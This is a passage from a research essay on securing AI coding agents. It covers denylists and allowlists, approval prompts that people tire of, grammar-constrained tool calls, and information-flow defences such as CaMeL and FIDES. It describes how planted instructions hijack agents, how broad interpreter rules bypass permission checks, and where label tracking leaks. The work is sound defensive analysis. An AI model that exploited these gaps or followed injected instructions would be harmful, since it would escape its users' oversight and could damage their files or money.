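2. Nobody noticed, because every pattern in the automated tests and the first few updates had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard accepts anything, so Falcon never had to look up the missing value.
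3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required something specific in field 21. A program that validates updates approved them, because it assumed that Falcon would supply all 21 values.
4. Falcon tried to read value 21 from a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

The mistake resembles a parser differential, since the validator and the matching program were written for different numbers of values. More testing of the validator against the written definition would not have helped, because the validator already followed the definition and the wrong number was in Falcon's code.

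By 29 July about 99% of installations of the affected type were online again. CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it, and added tests without wildcards for every field. It also began releasing new patterns to small groups of machines first and letting customers choose when to receive them. Staged releases limit the harm from a bad pattern, but they also delay useful patterns for the machines that get them last.

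### What current tests measure

AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, tests how well antivirus products work and how often they raise false alarms. Its *Malware Protection Test* (2026) used 10,000 recent malicious files that were common among real users, with variants grouped so that no single threat dominated. The laboratory stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February 2026 and tested 20 fully updated consumer products at the beginning of March.

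Each product first scanned the files without an internet connection and then with one, which gave it access to the company's online signatures and reputation data. The testers then ran any file that the scans had missed, so that behaviour monitoring could act. A product failed on a file if it neither prevented nor reversed all the changes the file made. The results for some of the products were:

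| Product | Detected offline | Detected online | Stopped in the end | Files that got through | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.97% | 3 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 7 | 3 |
| F-Secure | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.98% | 2 | 19 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 99.09% | 91 | 8 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 83 | 54 |
| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% | 21 | 14 |

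The average product missed about 880 files when it scanned offline and 320 when it scanned online, but only 21 when it could also monitor the files as they ran. The offline figure reflects more than signatures, because products also use heuristics offline, sometimes more aggressive ones than they use online. Ten of the 20 products rely on just three scanning engines, so the average also gives some engines extra weight.

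AV-Comparatives penalizes products for blocking harmless files. F-Secure let through the fewest malicious files but received a lower award than Kaspersky because it raised 19 false alarms. The report gives the number of false alarms but not the number of harmless files scanned, so the false-alarm rates can't be calculated.

The results are far better than Dye's 45%, but they do not show that antivirus has improved by that much. The companies had about a month to analyse the samples before the test, whereas the attacks that Krebs on Security warned about were less than a day old. A laboratory can also test products only against threats that somebody has already found, so its results are not direct evidence about undiscovered programs or ones that an author adjusts until the products miss them.

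The *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (AV-Comparatives, 2026), which used threats from live web addresses, similarly notes that a perfect score means only that a product blocked all the widespread samples in the test. If the 212 test cases were a random sample of current threats, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.4%, at the 95% confidence level. The score sets no limit on the failure rate for threats unlike those in the sample.

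### How far the comparison with agents holds

Like a list of antivirus signatures, a denylist for an agent lags behind an open-ended set, in this case of harmful commands. Someone has to think of a command, or be harmed by it, before anyone writes a rule against it. An agent that can write scripts can also produce the same effect with an unlimited number of different scripts, much as server-side polymorphism gives each victim a new file.

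Antivirus companies have the advantage of pooling what they learn. When a new threat appeared on one of the 133 million computers reporting to Symantec, the company could write a signature to protect all the others. The projects in Chen and Lin's study seem to have written their short lists largely on their own. A company that makes a harness could collect dangerous commands from its users and distribute a common list. This list would cover programs that someone writing a list alone had never heard of, but not a script that a model writes for one task and never repeats. Signatures have the same limit, since one taken from a single customer does little for others when every copy differs.

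File reputation does not transfer well to coding agents either. It works because legitimate software usually exists in many identical copies, which makes a unique file suspicious. A coding agent routinely writes unique scripts, and nearly all of them are harmless.

Adding an entry to an agent's denylist also causes more disruption than adding an antivirus signature. Hardly anyone wants to run a file that steals bank passwords, so an accurate signature for it disrupts almost no one, and a company can accumulate millions of such entries. This is how Kaspersky could stop 9,997 of 10,000 malicious files with two false alarms. The commands missing from an agent's denylist are mostly ordinary tools, so rules against them would also block legitimate work.

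Keeping part of the detection secret on the antivirus company's own servers also stops malware writers from adapting quickly to new rules, according to AV-Comparatives. Agent denylists, by contrast, are often public.

An antivirus company, however, has little say over which programs its customers want to run, while the person who sets up an agent can decide what the model may request. A harness can offer a few narrow tools instead of a shell, or refuse every command outside a short list, much as Ranum wanted to do with the 30 programs. An agent that only answers customers' questions about their orders may need fewer than 30 kinds of action. A coding agent is harder to restrict this way because it has to run whatever programs its project uses and the new ones it writes.

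## Do lists of permitted actions do better?

An allowlist blocks programs its author has never heard of. But some of the programs a coding agent needs can run any other program, so an allowlist that includes them may permit almost everything.

An allowlist for a coding agent can't be exact either, because the actions it refuses form a blocked set *B*, and the proof about deletion checkers applies however the harness computes *B*. But completeness is easier to check for an allowlist. Someone writing one can check what each entry permits, while someone writing a denylist has to think of everything it leaves out.

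### Fail-safe defaults

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) describe the principle of fail-safe defaults, which is that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. They credit E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. Their argument, reproduced on the blog Shostack + Friends (2005), is that designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some objects, so refusing by default is safer. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which people quickly detect, while a mistake in one that excludes access tends to allow access that should have been refused, which "may go unnoticed in normal use".

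If a user forgets to put the project's test command on an agent's allowlist, the agent stops and asks the first time it tries to run the tests, and the user adds the missing entry. If the user instead forgets to put a deletion program on a denylist, the agent can run it without asking, and the user may not discover the gap until weeks later, when looking for a file that has been deleted.

This asymmetry holds for omissions, but an allowlist entry that is too broad causes no refusal, so it can go unnoticed for as long as a gap in a denylist. Because missing entries interrupt people's work and overly broad ones don't, users constantly have a reason to widen the list and hardly ever have one to narrow it.

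Refusal isn't always harmless either. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, argues that denying access by default may no longer be sufficient for systems such as cars and planes. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could also do damage. For most of a coding agent's work, though, a wrongful refusal only causes a delay.

### Allowlists for ordinary computers

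Governments have long recommended allowlists for deciding which programs may run on a computer. In *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) expect allowlists to be much better than antivirus software at stopping unknown malicious programs because, as Ranum argued, nobody has to recognise a program as bad to block it. They also describe a "graylist" of programs whose status is still uncertain, which the system might refer to the user or an administrator. An agent's ask list works similarly.

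In their guide, Sedgewick and colleagues argue that a file name alone is too weak to identify a program on an allowlist, because an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a common harmless one. A folder is also weak unless only administrators can add files to it. They generally prefer to combine the publisher's digital signature with a hash of the file, although this takes more work to maintain. Allow rules for coding agents usually fall well short of this standard. For example, the rule `Bash(npm test *)` identifies a program only by its name in the command.

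According to the guide, allowlisting is most practical on centrally managed computers that always do the same kind of work. The easiest case is a public terminal that runs only a web browser. Organisations may need dedicated staff to maintain the list, and should first run the software in a monitoring mode to see how it handles events such as updates. A developer's machine, where an agent installs packages and writes new programs all day, is nearly the opposite of that terminal.

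Australia makes allowlisting part of the Essential Eight, a set of security measures from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) grades how fully an organisation has adopted them, and ASD's *Application control* gives the requirements for allowlists at each level:

| Level | What the allowlist must cover | Additional requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One | users' own folders and temporary folders on workstations | none |
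| Two | all of each workstation, and servers that face the internet | Microsoft's application blocklist, a yearly check of the rules, and central logs of what ran and what the system blocked |
| Three | the above, all other servers, and drivers | Microsoft's blocklist of vulnerable drivers |

Government organisations covered by the policy must reach Level Two. ASD is still revising its advice. Gliddon (2026) reports in *ASD evolves Essential Eight, introduces new Essentials series* that ASD has begun a further series, starting with business IT.

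From Level Two onwards, an organisation has to add a denylist to its allowlist. Microsoft says that attackers can use certain legitimate programs, including the Windows shell PowerShell, to get around application control. It recommends blocking these programs unless a business absolutely needs them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Microsoft recommended block rules* (2019) advised administrators to test the rules and apply them to any listed programs they weren't using.

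An allowlist needs this supplement because each entry permits everything the listed program can be made to do. For a calculator, that is little besides arithmetic, but an interpreter runs other programs from their text, so it can do whatever those programs do. Even a correct check that the interpreter is genuine and unaltered doesn't cover the script it is about to run.

Like any denylist, the supplement omits programs that nobody has yet recognised as able to run code. Microsoft credits outside security researchers with finding many of the programs on its list. But the supplement has much less to cover than a standalone denylist, because it only has to list programs that the allowlist already permits. An organisation that approved programs one at a time could do without most of it by never approving the interpreters. The supplement matters most where a single allowlist entry permits everything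 from one publisher or in one folder.

### How much an agent's allow rule permits

The agent in the running example may need to delete `build`, a folder of generated files inside the project. A user could permit this with any of three rules:

| Allow rule | What it covers | Could it permit a forbidden deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| `Bash(rm -r build)` | one exact command | only if the shell is working outside the project |
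| `Bash(rm *)` | `rm` with any arguments | yes |
| `Bash(python *)` | any program written in Python | yes, along with anything else the user's account can do |

Claude Code's separate check on critical paths would still stop some deletions under the second rule, and a sandbox could limit what all three rules allow. Without these protections, the third rule restricts almost nothing. Anthropic calls allow rules for interpreters "essentially equivalent in practice" to permitting any shell command. The harness can't fix this by inspecting each script, because Rice's theorem rules out a general method for telling which scripts have the forbidden effect.

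Some development tools have the same problem as interpreters, because they set up an environment and then run whatever command follows their name. Anthropic warns that an allow rule with a wildcard after such a tool's name permits every command the tool can start. In its documentation, the company recommends a separate rule for each inner command, naming both the tool and the command.

Many users will want a rule between the first two in the table, such as one that allows `rm` on any file in the project. Anthropic warns that patterns like this, which constrain a command's arguments, are fragile. Its example is an allow rule meant to let a download program fetch pages only from GitHub. The pattern doesn't match a request that puts an option before the address or uses HTTPS, although both go to GitHub. These mismatches are fairly harmless in an allow rule, since they only lead to extra prompts.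 Putting a wildcard too early in the rule is more dangerous, because it can match the word that determines what the program does, or an option that makes it start another program. Claude Code shows a warning at startup if an allow rule has this form.

Auto mode has a built-in list of programs that can run other code, and this list overrides broad allow rules. It serves much the same purpose as Microsoft's blocklist. Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete", and Chen and Lin found a gap in auto mode's list.

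In the forum thread *Serious permissions model for auto-run commands*, a user explains why they didn't dare use Cursor's allowlist, which Cursor called only a best effort. They understood the list to match only the beginning of a line, so an entry for a harmless command that changes folders would also have permitted any command joined to the end of it. The user's agent regularly wrote such lines, and some of them changed live infrastructure. Claude Code avoids this problem by requiring permission for every part of a line. The user suggested permitting specific commands with their arguments, as in the first row of the table.

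### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Even narrow entries can be dangerous together. An agent allowed to read customer records and send email can email the records to a stranger. An entry that permits only `npm test` lets the agent run whatever tests the project contains, and a coding agent's job includes editing those tests. An allowlist entry specifies only the text of a command, so its author has to consider every state in which the command might run, including states that other permitted actions can create.

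Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can trace all such combinations in a general model of access rights. The model is a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell contains the rights that the subject has to the object. In one of their examples, Sam creates two files and lets Joe run the first and read the second:

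| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | own | own |
| **Joe** | execute | read |

A fixed set of commands can change the matrix. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, performs a short series of operations. An operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. Commands contain no loops, so each one is easy to understand by itself.

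The matrix is *safe* for a particular right if no sequence of commands can enter that right into a cell that lacked it just before. Almost no useful system meets this definition literally, because owners are supposed to be able to share their files. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects such as Sam from the matrix before checking whether a right could spread among the rest.

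They proved that safety is undecidable by building a computer out of access rights. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The access matrix can imitate it as follows:

1. Each cell of the tape has its own subject, which holds a right to itself named after the symbol in that cell.
2. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The last subject has a right called *end*.
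3. The subject at the machine's current position also holds a right named after the machine's state.
4. Each possible move has a command that checks for the current state and symbol, deletes those two rights, and enters rights for the new state and symbol. If the machine moves past the last cell, the command also creates a new subject.

For example, suppose the machine is in state *q* at the second cell, which contains *X*. Its instructions are to write *Y*, move left and go into state *p*. One command makes these changes:

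| Subject | Rights to itself before | Rights to itself after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *W* | *W*, *p* |
| 2 | *X*, *q* | *Y* |
| 3 | *Y* | *Y* |
| 4 | *Z*, *end* | *Z*, *end* |

The right named after the machine's final state enters the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decides safety could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is a form of the halting problem. Harrison and colleagues add that safety can be undecidable even for a single fixed set of commands, if those commands simulate a machine that can run any program.

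Safety becomes decidable in more restricted models, such as one that allows each command only a single operation. Such a command can't both create a subject and give it rights, so creating many subjects achieves no more than creating one, and a checker needs to try only sequences of limited length. The proof wrongly assumed that deletions could never matter, but Tripunitara and Li found and fixed this mistake in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, so the result stands. But the model is too weak for most purposes, since even creating a file and making somebody its owner takes two operations.

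Another restriction is to forbid the creation of new subjects and objects. The matrix then has finitely many possible contents, so safety is decidable. However, Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is complete for polynomial space, so the time needed to solve it probably grows exponentially with the size of the system.

Other models are both useful and easy to check. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara reject the "myth" that safety is undecidable wherever owners can share access as they choose. They give an algorithm for a well-known scheme by Graham and Denning, with a running time that grows with the cube of the input size. The take-grant model represents rights as a graph and has a few fixed rules for changing it. Checking safety in this model takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even if users can create any number of objects.

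The theorem is about the spread of access rights, so it applies to deleted files or leaked records only by analogy. It also allows proofs about particular systems, as Harrison and colleagues emphasise. If an agent has five tools that accept only specified kinds of value, someone may well be able to check every combination. This is much easier if no tool can change what another tool does. A coding agent with a shell doesn't meet that condition, because it writes files that its permitted commands then run.

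### The people who answer the prompts

When an agent needs a command that its allowlist doesn't cover, the harness usually asks a person. The 93% approval rate that Chen and Lin rely on comes from Anthropic's article about building auto mode. Anthropic mentions it in passing, without saying how many users or prompts it covers, and gives no more detail about its later figure of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful person will approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But people can reject a plan because they would prefer another one, so the two rates are hard to compare.

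Anthropic reports more direct evidence from an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if testers were getting tired. The testers had no files of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing prompts with a reviewing model. Still, a reviewer who refused only 5% of dangerous commands would provide very little of the protection that an allowlist is supposed to get from human review.

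Developers describe similar habits in their own work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the research platform Prolific. Of these users, 64% said they approved at least one of seven types of action without close review "often" or "very often". For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The sample doesn't represent developers in general, and people may not remember or admit how carelessly they approve actions.

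The survey also indicates that developers who are careful elsewhere aren't more careful with approval prompts. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review.

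Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve actions without careful review for four of the seven types, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The survey can't establish that inspecting diffs caused the difference, because careful developers may be more likely to inspect them.

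Users can also avoid prompts by adding allow rules. When someone approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code usually saves a rule for all future sessions in the same project. The rule covers only what the option displayed, but it stays in effect after the task that made it seem reasonable. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier research that found a permission given in advance may not fit a later situation.

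The rules people write for themselves are often much broader. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow rule for the shell. It adds that 5% permit any shell command and another 43% permit an interpreter, which allows almost anything. It doesn't make clear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. Nearly all the people with a shell rule had one this broad if the figures cover all active users, and nearly half did if they cover only rule writers.

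## What does a restricted action grammar guarantee?

A developer can replace the agent's shell with a few narrow tools instead of writing an allowlist for the shell. The action grammar, a formal description of every tool call the agent can express, may then be small enough to examine in full.

Suppose the agent in the running example only has to clear out generated files. The developer replaces the shell with a single tool:

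```
call   → delete_build_output(folder, mode)
folder → build | dist | coverage
mode   → preview | delete
```

The arrow means "consists of", and `|` separates alternatives. Three folders and two modes give six possible calls:

| Folder | `preview` | `delete` |
|---|---|---|
| `build` | lists the compiled files | deletes them |
| `dist` | lists the packaged files | deletes them |
| `coverage` | lists the test reports | deletes them |

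A reviewer can consider all six in a few minutes. The review must also cover the tool's own code, because each call may run on a machine in any state. The tool has to look for the folder inside the project, wherever the agent is working, and confirm that it is a real folder and not a link to somewhere else. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this review, because the tool is one short program that somebody can read, test or even prove correct.

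If the tool is correct, the agent cannot delete a file outside the project, even if an attacker controls every word the model writes. But the restriction also blocks nearly everything else a coding agent might need to do, and adding the shell back would undo the protection.

### Generating only valid calls

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Constrained decoding intervenes at every step:

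1. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary.
2. A parser that has read the output so far finds the tokens that would keep it the beginning of at least one valid call.
3. The decoding software sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the output and returns to step 1.

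*From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) gives the exact rule for step 2. Let *G* be the set of valid calls and *x* the output so far. The software allows a token with text *v* if *xvy* is in *G* for some continuation *y*. It allows the special token that ends the output only if *x* is in *G*.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves from this rule that every finished output is a valid call. After each step, the text can still be completed into a valid call, and the output can end only when the call is complete. However, *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that the rule does not guarantee that the output will finish. If the model reaches a length limit halfway through a call, the harness receives a fragment and must discard it.

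For example, suppose the model has written `delete_build_output(` and each folder name is a single token. The model gives probability 0.50 to `src`, which contains the source code, 0.30 to `build`, 0.15 to `dist` and 0.05 to `coverage`. The software removes `src` and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.50, which gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The source code is safe, but the agent may now delete a different folder from the one the model would have named. An agent can usually answer in words instead of calling a tool, but here the model has already started the call.

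Tokens often do not line up with the symbols of a grammar. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), one token may contain part of a symbol or span several. If the grammar allows a model to delete `coverage` but not `cache`, and the vocabulary splits folder names into fragments, a model that would otherwise output `cache` might begin with `c`. The software allows this because `coverage` also begins with `c`, but the model can then only complete `coverage`.

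### Checking the finished call instead

A harness can also let the model write freely and then check the finished call against a schema, which specifies the fields a call must have and the values each may take. If the call is invalid, the harness rejects it and returns an error. This gives the same protection as constrained decoding, since no call outside the grammar runs. It wastes some attempts, but if a model requests `src`, the error shows that `src` is not allowed, and the model can choose a different action.

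The two methods also differ in the probabilities they give valid outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes five binary digits, with all 32 strings equally likely. The grammar accepts 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. If the software discards invalid strings and tries again, each of the 17 valid strings has probability 1/17. Under constrained decoding, both first digits are allowed, so the model begins with 0 half the time and must then continue with zeros. This gives 00000 probability 1/2 and each of the other valid strings 1/32.

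Özgü and colleagues reduce this distortion by training a small model to estimate how likely each permitted token is to lead to a valid ending. On average across their test grammars, decoding with this correction brought the results four to five times closer to the ideal distribution, by a standard statistical measure, and took at most 1.25 times as long as plain constrained decoding.

Checking the finished call is worthwhile even when constrained decoding produced it. The check takes almost no compute, and it catches calls cut short by a length limit, errors in the decoding software, and differences between the decoder's grammar and the harness's.

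### Does constrained decoding make answers worse?

Developers have long suspected that forcing a model into a format makes it less accurate. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions it cannot. Let the tokens of the correct answer have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₜ when the model writes freely, and let *Z*₁, *Z*₂, …, *Z*ₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step. The probability of the correct answer is then:

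- without constraints: *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ
- with constraints: (*p*₁/*Z*₁) × (*p*₂/*Z*₂) × … × (*p*ₜ/*Z*ₜ)

No *Z* is greater than 1, so the second product is at least as large as the first. The proof assumes that the grammar can express the correct answer and that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer are the same in both cases. The proof is consistent with the binary example, where a string such as 10000 has probability 1/32 with or without the constraint. That string is less likely under constrained decoding only when compared with repeated attempts.

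Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that constrained decoding matched or beat free generation when the prompt and expected format were the same. The gains were most consistent when the constraint ruled out impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters.

Much of the harm attributed to constrained decoding seems to come from the prompt. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. Asking for a format such as JSON or XML lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while enforcing the format during decoding accounted for 1.6 points. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. One of them, GPT-5.4-nano, also did well with enforced JSON but lost 59.4 points on mathematics when the decoder enforced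 XML, so developers still need to test the particular combination of model and format.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a much larger loss in a task close to an agent's work. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turned 200 requests into calls to a calendar tool. When the prompt asked for JSON, all the calls were valid and 91.5% were correct. When the decoder enforced the schema, all the calls were still valid but only 48.0% were correct. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid call for 180 minutes.

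Removing invalid calls cannot by itself explain this drop. The model's unconstrained calls were already valid, so a decoder that allowed every valid call would have had almost nothing to remove, and by the inequality above it could not have made the correct calls less likely. Either the decoder was stricter than the validity check, perhaps about spacing or field order, or the prompt or software differed in some other way. Ray's result is still a useful warning, because a dashboard counting valid calls would not have shown the drop.

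Ray recommends letting the model reason in ordinary text first and constraining only the final answer, as do Lee and colleagues. None of the three studies tested the largest current models, which probably have less trouble with formats.

### What a valid call leaves open

A grammar guarantees the form of a call. The six-call tool is safe because the form of each call determines almost everything about it, but most useful tools have at least one free-text field. An email tool, for example, needs a message, and a schema can require that the message be a string without restricting what it means.

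*Decode-Time Grammars* measures the freedom in an output by adding up log₂ of the number of permitted tokens at each step. If each option is one token, a call to the deletion tool has log₂ 3 + log₂ 2, or about 2.6 bits. A message of 20 tokens, chosen freely from a vocabulary of 100,000, has about 332 bits. A tool that accepts a shell command as a string allows everything the shell allows, however strict the rest of its schema is.

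The grammar also applies to one call at a time, so it does not rule out a harmful sequence of individually acceptable calls. It limits what the model can request, but the effect of a request depends on the tool's code. If a bug makes `preview` mode delete files, all six calls will still be valid under the grammar.

An argument in a tool call can be valid but come from the wrong person. Suppose an agent pays bills through a tool that takes an account number and an amount. An account number the user typed has the same form as one an attacker planted in an email. To treat them differently, a harness needs a record of where each value came from, called its provenance.

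### Tracking where an argument came from

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and gives anything computed from that data a label at least as restrictive. A policy can then forbid a payment to an account number that came from an email, whether or not the email looks suspicious.

This is difficult with a language model because everything it reads can influence everything it writes. Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between a privileged model, which plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but cannot call tools. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues built on this idea, the privileged model writes a program for the user's task before it sees any outside data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels and checks a policy before each sensitive call.

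CaMeL's protection depends on the program not letting untrusted data decide what happens next and on the interpreter tracking labels correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found failures of both kinds. With the policies switched off, the planner, when asked to follow the instructions in a file, sometimes wrote a program that carried out whatever instructions the file contained.

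CaMeL's label tracking also has gaps. If a program changes a variable only when some secret condition holds, CaMeL marks the variable as secret when the change happens but not when the program skips it, even though the unchanged value reveals just as much about the condition. CaMeL also retries failed programs from outside the interpreter, so the outcome of each attempt can reveal one untracked bit. CaMeL has no theorem that excludes such gaps, and its developers call formalisation a crucial direction for further work.

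*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FIDES, which labels data by integrity (whether it is trusted) and confidentiality (who may read it). A consequential call may run only if trusted data led to it, and information may go only to people allowed to read it.

Under these rules, reading a single untrusted email would make the whole conversation untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only their names. For a request to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, it works as follows:

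1. The planner calls the email tool. FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable.
2. The planner asks a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise that variable. FIDES stores the summary in a second variable.
3. The planner calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the second variable.

A malicious email can spoil the summary but cannot change the recipient, because the planner never reads the email. If the planner needs information from the emails, such as whether one requests a meeting, it can get a yes-or-no answer from the separate model. Constrained decoding can limit the output to yes or no, and a policy may accept the answer because it carries only one bit of untrusted information.

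Costa and colleagues think a Boolean value is unlikely to carry an attack. That is reasonable for an attack that inserts new instructions, but one bit can still determine whether a payment is sent. Their experiments also left out constrained decoding, so they did not test the claim directly.

The formal guarantee, which Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, is that confidential data does not flow directly into places where an outsider can see it. It does not cover what an outsider can infer from which tools the agent calls. The researchers considered a stronger property that would cover this but thought it would block too much useful work. The guarantee also assumes that every source is labeled correctly and that the user's messages, the system's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. The proof treats the model as deterministic, which models usually aren't.

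Garby and colleagues prove the stronger property, called noninterference, for LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value carries a label. Changing secret data cannot change the probabilities of the public results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Likewise, changing untrusted data cannot change trusted results. The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running, and a computer has checked the proof. The interpreter in the proof is the same one that calls the model, so the agent does not rely on a separate, unverified version that could behave differently.

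Even with the theorem, developers must label data sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. LLMbda also has an `endorse` operation, which marks untrusted data as trusted. Some tasks need it, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file, but once a program endorses a value, the policy no longer protects against that value. Secrets remain protected because endorsement changes only the integrity label.

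### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, measures how well agents complete tasks in simulated applications and whether planted instructions can hijack them. Costa and colleagues ran its 97 user tasks with GPT-4o, now an old model. Without policies, planted instructions really did hijack an ordinary agent in 152 trials. With policies on, none did, but both the ordinary agent and FIDES completed fewer tasks even when nobody was attacking them:

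| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policies on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, policies on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

FIDES recovers some of the performance lost to the policies but remains 34 points behind the unprotected agent. Part of the loss comes from the extra complexity, since FIDES's completion rate was 23.7 points lower than the ordinary agent's even with policies off. The paper's introduction puts this loss at 6.3%, which does not match its results for GPT-4o. A stronger model handles the variables better. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks under policies, compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

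A better model cannot remove all of the loss. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the calls or final response it requires depend on what the data contains. About 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks are data-dependent. Many of the banking failures were refusals the policy was designed to produce, because the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in an untrusted file.

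Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's policies similarly reduced task completion on the 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of runs without its policies and 37.5% with them. Their own agent, Randori, which is written in LLMbda, completed 75% with its checks always on. Across three models, attacks on Randori succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment using instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The genuine and forged instructions came from the same source, so provenance could not distinguish them.

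Randori's advantage depends partly on endorsement. Without it, the completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another, though no attack succeeded. The comparison with CaMeL is uncertain because it uses only 16 tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals are ±19 points for Randori and ±27 points for CaMeL.

Much of the security comes from planning before reading, even without labels. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file that the program for the user's task would never include. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence of how well the label checks work.

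Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller loss of completed tasks in *PACE*, at most three percentage points on eight benchmarks. Just before a call runs, PACE checks where its arguments came from and whether the user authorized its effects. However, the version they tested can restore calls that one of its checks has blocked, and can repair a call without checking the result again. Their full guarantee applies only to a stricter version that they did not test, and only to data flows and effects that the tools' schemas describe. PACE and Randori, the two systems with the smallest losses, both keep them small partly by making exceptions to their strictest rules.

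### Narrowing what agents can say to each other

A grammar can also restrict what an agent reads. This matters when a personal assistant negotiates with a company's agent, because the assistant has to respond to the other agent's messages and cannot plan everything beforehand. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a firewall between the two that translates each incoming message into a fixed set of fields. For travel planning, these include the destination, price per night and star rating, with no field for general remarks.

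A language model does the translation because people and agents write dates and prices in many ways. An attacker might manipulate this model, so ordinary software then checks every field and removes anything outside the permitted vocabulary. Names are harder to list in advance, so the firewall replaces each one with a label such as `hotel_3` and restores the original when the assistant replies. This keeps an instruction hidden in a hotel's name from reaching the assistant.

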